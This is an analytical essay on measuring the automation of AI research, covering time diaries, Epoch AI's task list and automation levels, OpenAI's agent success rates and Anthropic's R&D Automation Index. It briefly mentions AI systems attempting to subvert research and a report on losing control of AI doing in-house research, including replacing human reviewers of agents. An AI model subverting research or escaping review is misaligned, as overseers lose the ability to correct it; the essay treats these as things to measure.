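Surveys of ordinary programmers have the same problem. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites one survey in which developers spent more than 60% of their time on coding, broadly defined to include debugging and restructuring code, while a study of 5,971 Microsoft developers concluded that they spent little time on development. The rare breakdowns of time spent on a research project are similarly ambiguous. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) reports on a small project on generating exam questions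 with AI, which took about 80 hours. Building and operating the software took 52.5% of that time, and framing the problem took 10%. This looks like Owen's pattern, but the software category also included non-routine troubleshooting, which can require a lot of judgement.

### Keeping a time diary instead

A time diary records what participants are doing throughout ordinary working days, so it doesn't rely on their memory. The participants, or software on their computers, make the entries using categories that the researchers fix in advance. METR did something similar for part of its trial. Its staff watched screen recordings of 74 tasks and labelled what the programmers were doing, which gave detail that a questionnaire about "coding" would mostly have missed. When the programmers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share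 prompting, reviewing the AI's output and waiting for it. They were also idle somewhat more often.

No frontier company appears to have published such a diary for its researchers. Owen and one of the eight participants suggested tracking time directly. Chan and colleagues made a more detailed proposal in March 2026, but the software for it did not yet exist.

Chan and colleagues propose having an AI system classify the activity on each researcher's screen. Eight categories cover ordinary research, such as designing experiments, running and monitoring them, analysing results and attending meetings. Three more cover directing AI coding assistants, reviewing their output and fixing their errors. The company would report the mean and median share of time in each category and repeat this over the years. Chan and colleagues would take a shift in time from the first group to the second as strong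 evidence of automation.

They rate the idea as moderately feasible. Employees may object to software that watches their screens, and a detailed breakdown could show competitors what a company is working on. The software would also miss work done away from a screen, such as solving a problem on a walk, and would count an hour of difficult review the same as an hour of easy typing. How employees spend their time can change for unrelated reasons too, such as a shift in the company's priorities.

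For these reasons, Chan and colleagues propose time tracking as one of fourteen metrics. Five are experimental, including tests of AI on research tasks and comparisons of people, AI systems and teams of both. Two are staff surveys, one on how much faster AI makes each type of task and the other on how far AI contributed to major decisions, such as launching a training run. Besides time tracking, the operational metrics are defects in AI-generated work and attempts by AI systems to subvert research. The last four are organisational: the number of researchers and the spread of their performance, how the company divides its computing power, what share of research spending goes on computing, and which actions AI systems may take without approval.

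Using both a diary and a survey would partly make up for the weaknesses of each. Once AI has taken over a task completely, people may stop thinking of it as part of their job and not mention it in a survey. A diary would show that they no longer spend time on it, but not whether the work got better.

Activity logs also need good categories. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), a test in which AI agents try to improve other models, used logs to work out where the agents' time went. On a set of mathematics problems, waiting and having answers graded took 76–91% of the agents' elapsed time. Across all the runs with a time breakdown, however, the categories covered between 35% and 95% of the time. The logs missed some of the remaining time, and the rest went on preparing data, editing and diagnosing faults, which are among the activities that matter most for distinguishing engineering from research.

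Chan and colleagues' categories put writing and debugging code in one entry, so they can't separate the time spent on each. A diary that used Epoch AI's 2026 list of more than sixty tasks could record time in much more detail, but it would be harder to label accurately. It would also need a second label for each stretch of work, recording who had set the goal, to show how much of each problem someone else had specified.

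## Epoch AI's list of more than sixty tasks

In a June 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho published a much more detailed task list than any the interviews and surveys had used. It divides a frontier company's research into six categories, each with several subcategories, and more than sixty tasks in total. The tasks have descriptions, concrete examples and ratings from 0 to 5 for how much Denain, Kwon and Ho think current AI systems automate them.

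Denain, Kwon and Ho drew on earlier literature and their own brainstorming. They didn't measure how long any task takes, so if AI could do fifty of the tasks but people still spent most of their week on the rest, the list alone wouldn't show it. They call the list a first attempt and ask researchers at AI companies to point out wrong descriptions and missing tasks. According to a notice on Epoch AI's newsletter, its posts give their authors' views and not necessarily the institute's.

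Epoch AI had other uses in mind for the list besides tracking the share of tasks that AI does. A company could sort records of its staff's AI use by task, with an approach like that of Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use AI while protecting their privacy. Companies could also use the same task names in their model cards, the documents they publish about new models, so that their claims about automation would be easier to compare.

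### The six categories

The second column of the table below follows the short summaries of each category in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which applies the taxonomy to the company's own agents. The other two columns show what each kind of work would start from and produce in the attention experiment that Hugging Face ran for SmolLM3.

| Category | What it covers | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
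| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Many possible changes to the model | A choice to test grouped-query attention |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | That choice | A plan for two models that differ only in attention |
| Build | Code and datasets | The plan | Training code and 100 billion tokens of filtered web text |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | The code and data | Two trained models and their scores |
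| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | The scores | A finding that the new method was no worse and used less memory |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | The finding | A written account for colleagues or the public |

Epoch AI also defines the categories by their inputs and outputs. In its example for the Run category, the input is a benchmark with its infrastructure and scaffolds (the software around a model that lets it use tools or work in several steps), and the output is the final results.

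Some of the tasks that Denain, Kwon and Ho mention show how fine-grained the list is. Deciding what experiment to run next and whether to scale up a post-training recipe fit most naturally under Decide. Writing code for experiments fits under Build, and writing a memo that summarises the key takeaways fits under Communicate.

None of the six categories matches a job title. If one sorts work by activity, Build and Run are mostly engineers' work, and Decide and Analyze are mostly scientists' work. Both roles communicate, and both do Design, which includes research ideas as well as engineering specifications. A forecaster using the taxonomy to define an automated engineer would therefore have to choose individual tasks rather than whole categories.

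### Monitoring runs, hardware and serving

The Run category has three subcategories. Monitoring runs means watching training, reinforcement learning and evaluation runs, catching problems and getting the runs back on course. (Reinforcement learning is post-training that rewards a model for answers that score well.) Hardware infrastructure operations means keeping large clusters working, in use and quick to recover from faults. Inference reliability engineering means doing the same for the service that runs finished models for users. (Inference is using a trained model to produce output.)

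The two faults in SmolLM3's training, slow data loading and a repeated random seed, took similar work to detect and diagnose, but the fixes differed. The team fixed the first by replacing a program, but had to restart the run to fix the second. An AI system that monitored logs well and found causes quickly might still be a poor judge of when to discard a run.

Hardware operations matter more as clusters grow. Suppose a GPU fails on average once every 50,000 hours, or a little under six years. A cluster of 20,000 GPUs would then have a failure about every two and a half hours, and a run that needs all of them would stop almost ten times a day. At the same rate, a cluster of eight GPUs, which a university group might use, would have a failure about every nine months, and hardly anyone would treat recovery as a separate job.

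Serving is a less obvious fit for a list of research tasks, because a company with millions of customers needs serving whether or not it does research. There is some reason to include it, since in reinforcement learning a model has to produce answers before anything can score them, and the agents that help researchers also depend on inference. Still, automating the part that only serves customers would not make research any faster, even though it would raise the share of tasks that AI does.

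### What the loop of hypothesis, experiment and result leaves out

Owen later gave Denain, Kwon and Ho feedback on their list. The list covers several kinds of work missing from the loop that researchers described in the 2024 interviews.

One of these is deciding how much computing power each project gets. Owen's eight tasks include fitting jobs onto a cluster's processors, but someone has to decide first which projects may use the cluster and for how long. When experiments have to wait for computing power, as one of Forethought's interviewees reported, the allocation determines which hypotheses anyone tests.

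Epoch AI's list also includes communication, as its own category, and the study of outside work, under Analyze. Owen's participants mentioned both activities, but the loop leaves them out. The list also adds hardware operations and serving. These were less prominent in the interviews, probably because few participants came from frontier companies, which have the biggest clusters and the most users.

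These additions broaden what "automating AI research" means. Even if a system could complete the loop of proposing a hypothesis, testing it and interpreting the result, a company using it would still need people, or other AI systems, to divide up the computing power, replace broken hardware and tell the rest of the organisation what to change.

### The rules for dividing the work

Denain, Kwon and Ho split a task if they thought AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. "Fix failed runs" would be too broad under this rule, because AI might learn to find an error message in a log years before it could recognise that a run with normal-looking logs is producing a bad model.

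The rule suits a list intended for forecasting, but it is slightly circular. Applying it requires a view about what AI will automate first, which is one of the things the list is supposed to help people find out. If two parts of a task seemed equally hard in 2026 and AI then mastered one much sooner, the list would have them under a single entry. Epoch AI could then split the entry, and it does plan to revise the list.

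Epoch AI also divided tasks more finely where the work requires "taste", or research judgement, because people disagree about how soon AI will have it. This gives more detail where the disagreement is greatest, but it also affects any simple count. Suppose AI does 54 of the 60 tasks on a list, or 90%, and the other 6 all require judgement. Splitting each of those 6 in two lowers the share to 54 of 66, or about 82%, although AI is doing the same work as before. Anyone who tracks the share over time would need to keep rating the old version of the list alongside each new one.

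Epoch AI considered organising the tasks by the usual stages of model development (pre-training, post-training and inference). It decided against this because some tasks, such as writing code for experiments, would appear in several stages and others wouldn't fit naturally into any. Real training also doesn't divide cleanly into pre-training and post-training. For example, deciding whether to mix post-training examples into the pre-training data belongs to both stages.

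Their choice can hide differences between stages. AI might be much better at writing code for post-training experiments, which are often small and quick, than for a pre-training run on thousands of GPUs, and a single entry for experiment code would average over the two. Under their own rule for splitting entries, this difference would be a reason to divide the entry. They consider it workable to organise tasks by stage, so a later version could perhaps record the stage as a second label.

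### The six automation levels

The rating scale is now known as automation levels and runs from AL0 to AL5. The second column of the table paraphrases Epoch AI's definitions, and the third applies them to the example of finding out why a training run crashed overnight.

| Level | Definition | Diagnosing the crashed run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | AI adds nothing | An engineer reads the logs, reproduces the crash and finds the cause alone |
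| AL1, marginal | AI is occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up, but the work doesn't change | The engineer asks a chatbot what an unfamiliar error code means |
| AL2, assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI searches the logs of thousands of processors for the earliest error, and the engineer works out what caused it |
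| AL3, collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together | The engineer names three possible causes, an agent tests each one, and the engineer decides which explains the crash |
| AL4, leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks why the run crashed, and an agent investigates and returns a diagnosis for approval |
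| AL5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | An agent starts investigating when the run stops and finds the cause, and nobody needs to check it |

The higher levels partly reflect how much of the problem someone else has specified, which job titles mostly don't show. At AL3 a person directs the work closely, and at AL4 a person only makes a general request. To assign a level, a rater has to know how the work was done as well as the result. Claude's search for the upgrade fault that crashed Anthropic's training jobs would be AL4 if an engineer had only asked for the cause, but AL3 if the engineer had chosen each setting for Claude to try.

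The scale doesn't include a success rate. Suppose an agent correctly diagnoses seven crashes out of ten without help and gives a confident wrong answer for the other three. This sounds like AL4, since the agent usually completes the task from a high-level request. But if the engineers can't tell which three answers are wrong, they have to check all ten, and they might save so little time that AL2 would be a better description. Half of the participants in Owen's interviews named reliability as an obstacle, so this situation is probably common.

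Averaging the levels can also be misleading. A category with five tasks at AL5 and five at AL1 has an average of 3, and so does a category with ten tasks at AL3. In the first category, AI does half the tasks alone and barely helps with the rest, while in the second, people have to direct every task closely. Reporting the number of tasks at each level avoids this problem.

Companies and researchers may also interpret the top level, AL5, differently. Epoch AI applies it to a given task, however small. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic uses AL5 to describe an AI system that could also identify the problem, decide what work it requires, and develop, test and deploy a solution. On this reading, an agent that diagnosed every crash perfectly, but only after someone reported it, would not reach AL5.

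### Ability and permission

A low rating can mean either that AI is bad at a task or that a company doesn't let AI do it. OpenAI, for example, says that its people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems. As long as the company keeps that policy, the rating for these decisions will stay low, even if AI could make them well.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, addresses the risk that people could lose control of AI systems that do research inside companies. It considers the transfer of research to AI complete only when agents have both the capability and the authority to do the work, review it and make the decisions without people.

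They also distinguish two kinds of decision. Direction-setting means choosing which research questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorization means approving steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if wrong, such as an expensive pre-training run, the release of a model or a reduction in the oversight of agents. The Decide category in Epoch AI's taxonomy contains both kinds. Choosing the next experiment is direction-setting, while scaling up a post-training recipe would probably need authorization. A company might well let agents set direction years before it lets them authorize such steps, so a single rating for the whole category could be hard to interpret.

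Review is harder to place. Epoch AI's scale separates AL4 from AL5 partly by whether a person reviews the AI's work. If a company replaced its human reviewers with a second AI system, a task could move up to AL5 even though the agent doing it had not improved. Pistillo and colleagues treat the review of agents' work, including checking its quality and watching for harmful behaviour, as a separate function that a company can hand over. For measuring automation, it seems better to record separately who does the task and who checks it.

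### Paleka's shorter list

The AI researcher Daniel Paleka offers a much shorter list in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*. He is interested in which tasks a company should automate if it wants its researchers to get results back sooner, and gives these examples:

- turning instructions, whether vague or detailed, into code efficiently;
- working out what the user really intends and implementing that;
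- learning a researcher's intentions over time by working with them;
- running experiments once the code exists, and fixing minor problems with deployment;
- checking code for bugs and suspicious logic;
- finding anomalies in data and locating their source;
- monitoring experiments, reporting on progress and raising the alarm when something looks wrong.

Most of these tasks fit under Build, Run or Analyze, and reporting on progress fits under Communicate. Choosing a research direction and allocating computing power are absent. The two tasks about a user's intentions have no obvious place among the six categories, since an assistant needs to understand what someone wants whether it is writing code or analysing results. They are also more prominent when people work with AI, because a researcher who writes all their own code doesn't have to work out someone else's intentions.

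Paleka thinks these tasks are good targets partly because they take researchers a lot of time. Hiring research engineers to do them saves that time but adds communication overhead. The tasks also suit the available training methods. A company can generate many examples with correct answers or a clear reward, and since people do this work at a keyboard, it can train AI to imitate recordings of its own researchers.

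Judging ideas has neither advantage, because whether an idea was good may only become clear long after someone had it, and each project provides only a few such results to learn from. Paleka expects companies to try reinforcement learning on the whole path from idea to result, but he thinks the gains from the tasks on his list don't require any new invention in machine learning. He concludes that tests of whether AI can do research alone are a poor measure of how much a company is speeding up.

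A higher automation level does not necessarily mean that AI saves more time. Suppose one task takes a researcher ten hours a week, and AI at AL3 reduces that to four. Another takes one hour, and AI at AL5 reduces it to nothing. AI saves six times as much time on the task with the lower level. Epoch AI would probably agree, since it suggests using the list to survey researchers about uplift on each task, alongside the ratings.

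Paleka also warns that big research projects contain a lot of "dark matter", work that doesn't fit neatly into any category. An example might be remembering that an odd result from two months ago makes this week's plan pointless. Adding more entries to the list may not solve this, because much of the difficulty lies in connecting the tasks. Denain, Kwon and Ho make a similar criticism of the tests behind METR's time horizon, but their own ratings could have the same weakness if a rater considers each task in isolation. AI could be at AL4 on every task in a project and still need a person to connect them.

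### How far to trust the ratings

Denain, Kwon and Ho acknowledge that their ratings are quite subjective and suggest that internal benchmarks could provide better ones. They were also rating work inside companies that publish little about it. Asking the people who do the work would solve that problem, but those people have their own reasons to rate generously or strictly.

*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and agentic search, includes its core contributors' ratings of how autonomously AI had worked on each part of the research, on a scale from L1 (assisting with individual steps) to L5. They rated operational tasks such as experimentation and deployment as high as L4. They put the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithms at L2, and never above L3. These ratings sound plausible, but contributors who had set up the agents were judging their own setup,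 and the agents may well have had more help than the contributors remembered.

The two scales also aren't interchangeable, though both stop at 5. In *ZGCM-1*, AI at L4 plans, carries out and repeats work within objectives people set, and at L5 it also identifies research objectives and coordinates improvements across stages. An agent that monitored runs perfectly and never needed a person would be at AL5 for that task on Epoch AI's scale, but still at L4 in *ZGCM-1*. The lower levels differ too, because Epoch AI's AL2 requires a meaningful speed-up or improvement, whereas the ratings in *ZGCM-1* cover only autonomy, not productivity or the quality of the results.

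A simple check would be to have several researchers rate the same tasks without seeing each other's answers. If their ratings of "monitoring runs" ranged from AL2 to AL4, a later one-level rise in one person's rating would mean little.

People can also disagree about how to classify work because the categories overlap. The random-seed bug in SmolLM3 could count as Run, because the team was watching a run and had to rescue it, or as Analyze, because they were interpreting scores. Correcting the code was arguably Build, and scrapping 1 trillion tokens was a decision about what to continue. Two people sorting the team's records could reasonably produce different shares for all four categories. Denain, Kwon and Ho want to improve the categories so that they overlap less and leave less out, and to describe the tasks more precisely.

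### Whether a list of human tasks can describe AI research

Some tasks exist only because people have to inform each other. Denain, Kwon and Ho give the example of a memo summarising key takeaways, which AI systems may not need if they can communicate in other ways. If agents stopped writing such memos, AI could still be doing less than 100% of the listed tasks even after it had taken over all the research. Some reporting would probably continue for as long as people supervise the work, but they would use it to check what the AI had done.

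AI can also create work that nobody did before. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. Anthropic's staff reported doing extra work with Claude, which supports that premise. This is a reason to update the list regularly and report new tasks separately, but the share can still be useful for tasks that remain the same.

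Denain, Kwon and Ho also accept that the share may not indicate when AI progress will take off. Many experts expect automating AI research to set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up the research that makes AI better. Predicting this from the list would require knowing which tasks AI has to automate first. The acceleration could also start well before AI does everything, because AI would already be helping researchers substantially.

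AI might even make progress in ways that look nothing like today's research. In that case, Epoch AI writes, a list based on current human workflows would "completely miss the action" and would at least need updating. This is a large concession, but how much it matters depends on why each task exists.

People choose between experiments because computing power is scarce, and AI would have to choose for the same reason. A company with abundant AI labour, like the one in Forethought's thought experiment, would have far more ideas to test on the same cluster, so choosing well would matter even more. GPUs would also still fail. But memos and status meetings exist mostly because people can't share what they know directly. Decide and Run are therefore likely to describe research done by AI better than Communicate does.

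This reasoning applies only to tasks that people already do. It can't identify a kind of research that no laboratory has tried, and neither can brainstorming by people who know today's laboratories. Companies' records of what their agents spend time on would be a better place to look for tasks missing from the list.

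## Task lists drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own records

OpenAI and Anthropic both published records of this kind in September 2026, using different parts of Epoch AI's scheme. OpenAI sorted its agents' activity into the six categories, while Anthropic used the automation levels to rate how much of its research Claude did. OpenAI's figures therefore include everything the agents did, useful or not, and leave out work people did without them. Anthropic started from its employees' work, so its figures can include tasks in which AI does very little.

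### What OpenAI's agents work on

OpenAI classified the tokens written by coding agents in its research organisation by type of work. Every category grew between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and kept growing, and technical help and monitoring runs also grew notably. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the tokens.

Total use rose so quickly that a decline in any category would have been surprising. Until June, OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Use in a category could have doubled in that time while its share of the total fell.

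Some evidence besides the token counts also supports the growth in technical help from agents. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over those questions. This evidence is useful because it shows that people needed less help from colleagues, whereas token counts would rise even if the agents' advice were useless.

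The small share for planning is much harder to interpret, because stating a decision takes far fewer tokens than writing code. Suppose an agent proposes the next experiment in 2,000 tokens, then writes and debugs it in 500,000. Planning would make up 0.4% of its output, even though the agent chose the experiment. Anthropic's earlier figure of 9.9% for design and planning avoids this problem because it counts sessions, so the two companies may differ less than their figures do. OpenAI's direct statement that people still set its research priorities is better evidence about planning than the token share.

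Counting tokens also gives the heaviest users the most weight. In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used a little over $600 of tokens a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Out of every 100 researchers, the ten heaviest users therefore used at least $70,000 a day together, while the fifty lightest used at most about $30,000. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. If infrastructure builders are the heaviest users, the token shares could differ considerably from a typical scientist's use of agents.

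### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had done what researchers asked. It covered only tasks with a ground-truth outcome, meaning that the record showed whether the work had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed for each, and dropped those with uncertain outcomes. It also left out chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several of the length groups.

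Over the last six months of the data, however, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a one-line correction or a rescue from a completely wrong approach. An agent that needs one correction could still be at AL4, but one that needs steering at every step is at AL3 or below.

Requiring a clear outcome probably skews the sample toward engineering, because the value of a research idea can take a long time to become clear. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about how well agents decide or design.

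In a follow-up of 18 November 2026, OpenAI reported that agents were succeeding more often without human intervention. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI also estimated success rates by type of work. The figures below come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

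| Type of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The three lowest rates are all for building things, which OpenAI's agents did more than anything else in January. Failure may even raise the token count, because an agent that keeps retrying writes more than one that succeeds on the first try. The rates also differ within Epoch AI's categories. Launching and monitoring a training run both belong under Run, but TechRadar reports a considerably lower rate for launching.

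Because these success rates differ so much, the overall rate depends heavily on which tasks people delegate. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of monitoring and environment-building tasks, the agents would succeed 54% of the time at the rates in the table. If monitoring rose to 80% of the tasks, overall success would rise to 69%, even though the agents were no better at either task. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. Such changes could also lower the overall rate, since people who come to trust an agent tend to give it harder problems.

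In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam draws a much more sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's figures. He calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after allowing for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests. For Google, which released a similar chart for a single period, the figure is about nine minutes. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Naam also finds that this task length grew far more slowly at OpenAI from June to October than influential forecasts had implied.

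Success at long tasks at least doubled in seven months while the 80% length hardly moved, and these two results are compatible. In a rough model, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. In October the odds were 0.46/0.54, or 0.85, for two-to-four-hour tasks and 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, for tasks twice as long, so the factor was about 0.63. Raising the odds from 0.85 to 4, which is an 80% success rate, takes about 3.4 halvings of the length. That shortens a typical task in the two-to-four-hour group from about 170 minutes to about 16 minutes. The table applies the same model to March.

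| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length at which agents succeed half the time | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Length at which agents succeed 80% of the time | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The model's close match with Naam's figure is partly luck, because the model extrapolates from long tasks to very short ones and uses OpenAI's unadjusted rates. Still, it shows how agents could have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. Which of these matters more depends on how easily people can spot the failures.

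Part of the gap with METR's benchmark also arises because METR times generally skilled programmers rather than specialists. Naam acknowledges that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. That could reduce the 33-fold gap to roughly threefold.

### How Anthropic built its index

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a measure that it calls the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, in a post about measuring the pace of AI development. The most detailed news account of the method is IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology site. Anthropic built the index in five steps:

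1. It sampled 20% of the staff in the relevant departments for each week of July 2026.
2. Claude reconstructed what those people had worked on from Slack, the company's messaging system, and from other internal documents. This produced about 15,000 tasks.
3. Anthropic grouped the tasks into a tree with 542 nodes. Of these, 378 are categories at the finest level, and the other 164 are broader headings above them.
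4. It froze this list, which it calls a basket, so that later ratings would cover the same work.
5. Claude investigated how people did each kind of work and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude evaluator then assigned an automation level from AL0 to AL5.

In an invented example, an engineer writes on Slack that a training run crashed overnight, then posts the cause the next morning. Claude might record this as "diagnose a crashed run" and place it in a narrow category for failed runs, under a broader heading for monitoring. To rate that category for a given month, Claude would look for evidence of how staff handled such crashes. If the messages showed an engineer asking Claude for the cause and approving its diagnosis, the evaluator should choose AL4.

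Drawing tasks from records of work that people did is a big improvement on brainstorming a list or relying on memory, but it can only find work that leaves a written record. Research judgement is probably harder to find in Slack than debugging, because a decision to drop a bad idea may leave no messages, while a broken cluster can generate hundreds. A single month of records may also be unusual, since a team about to start a big training run does different work from one that has just finished.

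The 15,000 tasks average about 40 per category at the finest level. Common work such as fixing code probably accounts for many more, which would leave only a handful of examples for each rare decision.

Anthropic classified 26% of its August 2026 AI research and development as AL4, up from under 1% in February. *AI is now building AI* (Raj) reports that more than 90% was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) explains that the 90% includes the 26%, so at least 64% was at AL3, where people still make the decisions.

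Some press coverage made the result sound stronger than this. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described more than a quarter of the work as driven by Claude, but at AL4 a person still supervises and approves the work.

Anthropic calls the index a prototype and, according to Mint, plans to publish its new measurements regularly. On 5 November, co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of AI progress inside the company. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

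### How well the ratings hold up

Anthropic had Claude rate its own contribution and checked those ratings against employees' ratings. Claude and an employee chose exactly the same level 59% of the time, while two employees did so 35% of the time. Claude and an employee were within one level of each other 97% of the time.

The 97% is only slightly higher than chance would produce, because most of the work sits at two adjacent levels. Suppose two raters picked levels at random in roughly the proportions that Anthropic reported: 65% at AL3, 26% at AL4 and the remaining 9% at AL2. They would differ by more than one level only when one picked AL2 and the other picked AL4, which would happen 2 × 0.09 × 0.26 = 4.7% of the time. They would be within one level of each other about 95% of the time without knowing anything about the tasks.

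Real employees gave the same rating as each other only 35% of the time, while my two imaginary raters would do so about half the time. The employees must have spread their ratings more widely, so 59% is better than the comparison with my imaginary raters suggests.

 Chance agreement between such scattered ratings and Claude's would also be lower, so the 59% probably does contain some real information.

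Claude agrees with employees more often than they agree with each other, which can happen if the employees' ratings are noisy and Claude tends to pick the middle one. Suppose five employees rate the same task at AL2, AL3, AL3, AL3 and AL4. Only three of the ten possible pairs match, or 30%. If Claude picks AL3, it matches three of the five employees, or 60%, and is within one level of them all. These numbers are close to Anthropic's. If something like this happened, Claude predicts a typical employee's rating fairly well, but that rating could still be wrong.

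The headline figure depends on the boundary between AL3 and AL4, which agreement within one level doesn't test. If the evaluator had put every AL4 task at AL3, it would still have been within one level of the published rating every time, but the headline figure would have been 0% instead of 26%. Even if only a fifth of the work at each of the two levels belongs at the other, the true share at AL4 is 0.8 × 26 + 0.2 × 65, or about 34%. A more useful check would report how often Claude and employees agree on whether a task is at AL4, and which of them gives the higher rating when they disagree.

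The February figure is some evidence that the evaluator rarely mistook AL3 work for AL4. If half the work was at AL3 then, and the evaluator had rated a tenth of that half as AL4, the figure would have been at least 5%, but it was under 1%. This assumes that the February records were as complete as the August ones. If people wrote less about their use of agents in February, Claude might have rated the earlier work too low and exaggerated the rise.

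Outsiders can't yet check much of this. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff for a wider study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but argues that the details could help other companies go faster. Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing less detailed data than OpenAI. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its key metrics, and Campbell reports that Anthropic thinks other laboratories could produce the same index, with third parties validating the results.

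### What each task counts for

Calculating the share of work that AI leads requires deciding how much each task counts toward the total. If each of Anthropic's 378 finest categories counted equally, a 26% share would be about 98 categories. If each of the 15,000 sampled tasks counted equally, it would be about 3,900 tasks. Neither would mean 26% of employees' hours, because a task can take ten minutes or a month.

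An invented 40-hour week shows how much the choice matters. A researcher spends 4 hours deciding what to work on, 6 designing, 16 building, 6 on runs, 5 analysing and 3 communicating. AI leads all the building and the runs, but none of the other work. The token figures in the table are also invented.

| Category | Hours | Categories | Agent tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | 4 | 1 | 0.1 |
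| Design | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Build (AI leads) | 16 | 1 | 30 |
| Run (AI leads) | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Analyze | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Communicate | 3 | 1 | 1.9 |
| **Share that AI leads** | **55%** | **33%** | **84%** |

AI leads 22 of 40 hours (55%), two of six categories (33%), and 42 million of 50 million tokens (84%). The columns describe the same AI and the same researcher's week, measured in different units.

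The token column is the most misleading as a measure of automation, because agents produce most of their tokens on the tasks that people give them. A task that only people do has a weight of zero, however long it takes. If agents did all the building and nothing else, AI would lead 100% of the work measured by tokens, even though people still spent 24 hours a week on the rest. OpenAI reasonably used tokens only to describe what its agents do.

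Counting agents' hours has a similar problem. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that agents at OpenAI went from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day. Adding one day for the researcher gives 6.7 days, so AI accounts for 85% of the total regardless of what the agents achieve. Some agent hours are also idle. An October 2026 Anthropic study, described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, found that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

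Weighting tasks by human hours is better than counting categories for estimating how much of researchers' work AI could take over. Counting is easier, but splitting a category changes the share, as already noted for Epoch AI's list.

### When the work changes

Anthropic froze its basket of tasks so that its index couldn't rise just because employees moved to work that AI already does well. Statisticians measure inflation with a fixed list of goods for the same reason. If the list changed every month, they couldn't tell whether the total rose because prices went up or because people bought different things. The change in delegation therefore complicates Anthropic's index much less than it complicates OpenAI's success rates.

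The disadvantage is that the basket gradually stops resembling the job. Suppose AI takes over building and running in the invented week, and the researcher needs only 6 hours to supervise work that used to take 22. The other 16 hours go to a new activity that people lead and that wasn't in the basket, such as finding out why agents on different projects keep undoing each other's changes. The frozen index still shows AI leading 55% of the basket, but the researcher now spends only 6 of 40 hours, or 15%, on tasks that AI leads.

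At Anthropic, setting up, directing and supervising AI systems grew from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, Business Today reports. A basket from July 2026 probably includes this work as it was by then, but will soon give it too little weight if it keeps growing at that rate. The basket will also lack any kind of supervision that people invent later.

Priorities can shift for other reasons. At OpenAI, documented contributions to safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, partly because the company hired more people and partly because existing staff changed what they worked on. TechRadar reports that this was the largest absolute increase of any of OpenAI's research categories. If Anthropic made a similar change after July, its index would still give safety work its old weight, and could be too high or too low depending on how much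 of that work AI leads.

The basket also creates a problem for earlier dates. According to Campbell, Anthropic's chart goes back to August 2025, eleven months before the sampled work took place. The early readings therefore measure how far AI had automated the tasks of July 2026, rather than the tasks researchers were doing in 2025. If agents had made a tedious task unnecessary by spring 2026, it would not appear in the July sample, and the index would miss that automation.

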